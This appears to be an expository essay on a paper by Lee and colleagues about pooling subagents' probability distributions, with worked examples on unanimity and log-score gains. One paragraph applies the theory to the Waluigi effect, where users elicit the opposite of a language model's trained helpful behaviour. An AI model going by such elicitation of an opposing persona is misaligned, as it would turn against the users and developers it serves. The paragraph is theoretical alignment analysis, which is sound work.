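This compares outcomes drawn from the group's distribution with outcomes drawn from the subagent's own. A group is strictly unanimous if every Δ_i is positive.

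Two subagents can't achieve this when there are only two outcomes. If subagent i gives heads a probability of x_i and the group gives it x, the formula simplifies to

Δ_i = (x − x_i) ln[x_i/(1 − x_i)].

The logarithm is positive if x_i is above 1/2 and negative if it is below, so a subagent gains only if the group leans further than it does in the same direction. Either pool lies between the two members' probabilities, so at most one of them can gain. A and B lean in opposite directions, and under the logarithmic pool A loses 0.13 and B loses 0.42. If A gave heads 0.6 and B gave it 0.9, the logarithmic pool would be 0.79, and A would gain 0.08 while B lost 0.25.

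Under the linear pool, strict unanimity is impossible however many outcomes there are. Writing H for entropy and KL for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the weighted sum of the gains is

Σ_i w_i Δ_i = [Σ_i w_i H(p_i) − H(q)] − Σ_i w_i KL(q‖p_i).

A mixture of different distributions always has more entropy than its components have on average, so the bracket is negative. The divergences only lower the weighted sum further. Since the sum is negative, at least one member must lose.

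With three or more outcomes, a logarithmic pool can benefit everyone. The proof uses subagents who share a favourite outcome but differ about unlikely alternatives. Say two subagents with equal weights are planning an evening. Both most want to stay in, but one sometimes wants to swim and the other sometimes wants to go to the cinema.

| | Stay in | Swim | Cinema | Each subagent's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
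| Swimmer alone | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.01 | – |
| Filmgoer alone | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 | – |
| Linear pool | 0.89 | 0.055 | 0.055 | −0.10 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.934 | 0.033 | 0.033 | +0.04 |

Under the logarithmic pool, each subagent makes the other's outing very unlikely, so the agent stays in more often. Under the linear pool, both outings remain real possibilities, and the swimmer's dislike of the cinema outweighs its liking for swimming.

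Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution close enough to the pool of a strictly unanimous group is also the pool of some strictly unanimous group. But some sets of subagents can't form such a group with any positive weights. For example, exact copies of a subagent gain nothing from pooling, and slightly different copies can't all gain.

### Gains that don't reach the parts

How we group subagents doesn't affect their pool, but it can affect whether they all gain. Lee and colleagues prove that a subagent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. Suppose the swimmer is a logarithmic pool of two equally weighted parts. One gives staying in, swimming and the cinema probabilities of about 0.898, 0.101 and 0.001, and the other gives them about 0.817, 0.092 and 0.092. When the swimmer joins the filmgoer, the first part loses 0.07 because it detests the cinema, while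 the second gains 0.26. The group therefore benefits all its members if we count the swimmer as one subagent, but not if we count it as two.

Lee and colleagues also use the logarithmic pool to study how changing one part affects the others. Their example is the Waluigi effect, named after the villainous counterpart of the video game character Luigi. After developers train a language model to be helpful, users sometimes find it easier to elicit the opposite behaviour. In Lee and colleagues' account, if a helpful persona gains weight while the overall distribution must stay close to what it was, either another persona that leans the same way must lose weight or one that leans the opposite way must gain it. They offer this as a theoretical baseline, not as a description of components found in any particular network.

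### Is a higher log score a benefit?

The measure of benefit doesn't suit beliefs. Lee and colleagues begin with a more general theorem, in which a subagent's utility needn't match its probabilities, and their proof includes cases like this one. One subagent gives heads a probability of 0.9 but wants tails, and another gives heads 0.1 but wants heads. With equal weights, they pool to 0.5. Each now sees a 50% chance of getting what it wants, up from 10%, so both count as better off. But if these are beliefs about a coin, pooling has only made the subagents more hopeful, without changing how the coin will land.

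A forecaster would instead consider the log score it expects the group's forecast q to get, Σ_o p_i(o) ln q(o). This is highest when q equals its own forecast p_i, so no subagent expects to gain by replacing its forecast with a different one. Subagents may still have good reason to pool their beliefs, for example because others have seen evidence they haven't, but this measure doesn't capture that reason.

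The measure makes more sense for goals, because the group's distribution determines what happens. But the comparison with acting alone is a problem. If the swimmer's utility is ln p_i(o), it would do best by always staying in, for a utility of −0.12. Drawing from its own distribution gives it an average of −0.38, and drawing from the group's gives it −0.34. The swimmer gains from the group only because we assumed that, alone, it would sometimes go out, even though always staying in would maximize its utility.

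We could explain the swimmer's outings by supposing that it also values variety, and add the entropy of the distribution to its utility, as in the derivation of the logarithmic pool. The total is then highest under the swimmer's own distribution, where it is zero. Under any other distribution q, it is −KL(q‖p_i), which is negative. In the example, the swimmer loses 0.05 by joining the group. So by the measure used to derive the logarithmic pool, no subagent gains by joining a group that acts differently from itself.

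Groups may still be useful, because acting alone may not be an option. The swimmer and the filmgoer share one body, so they can't both spend the evening as they like. If they would otherwise draw lots for control of it, their disagreement point is the linear pool. The logarithmic pool raises each one's log score by 0.15 compared with the linear pool, and each also does better if we count entropy. For A and B, however, moving from 0.35 to 0.29 raises B's log score by 0.13 and lowers A's by 0.02, so A would rather draw lots.
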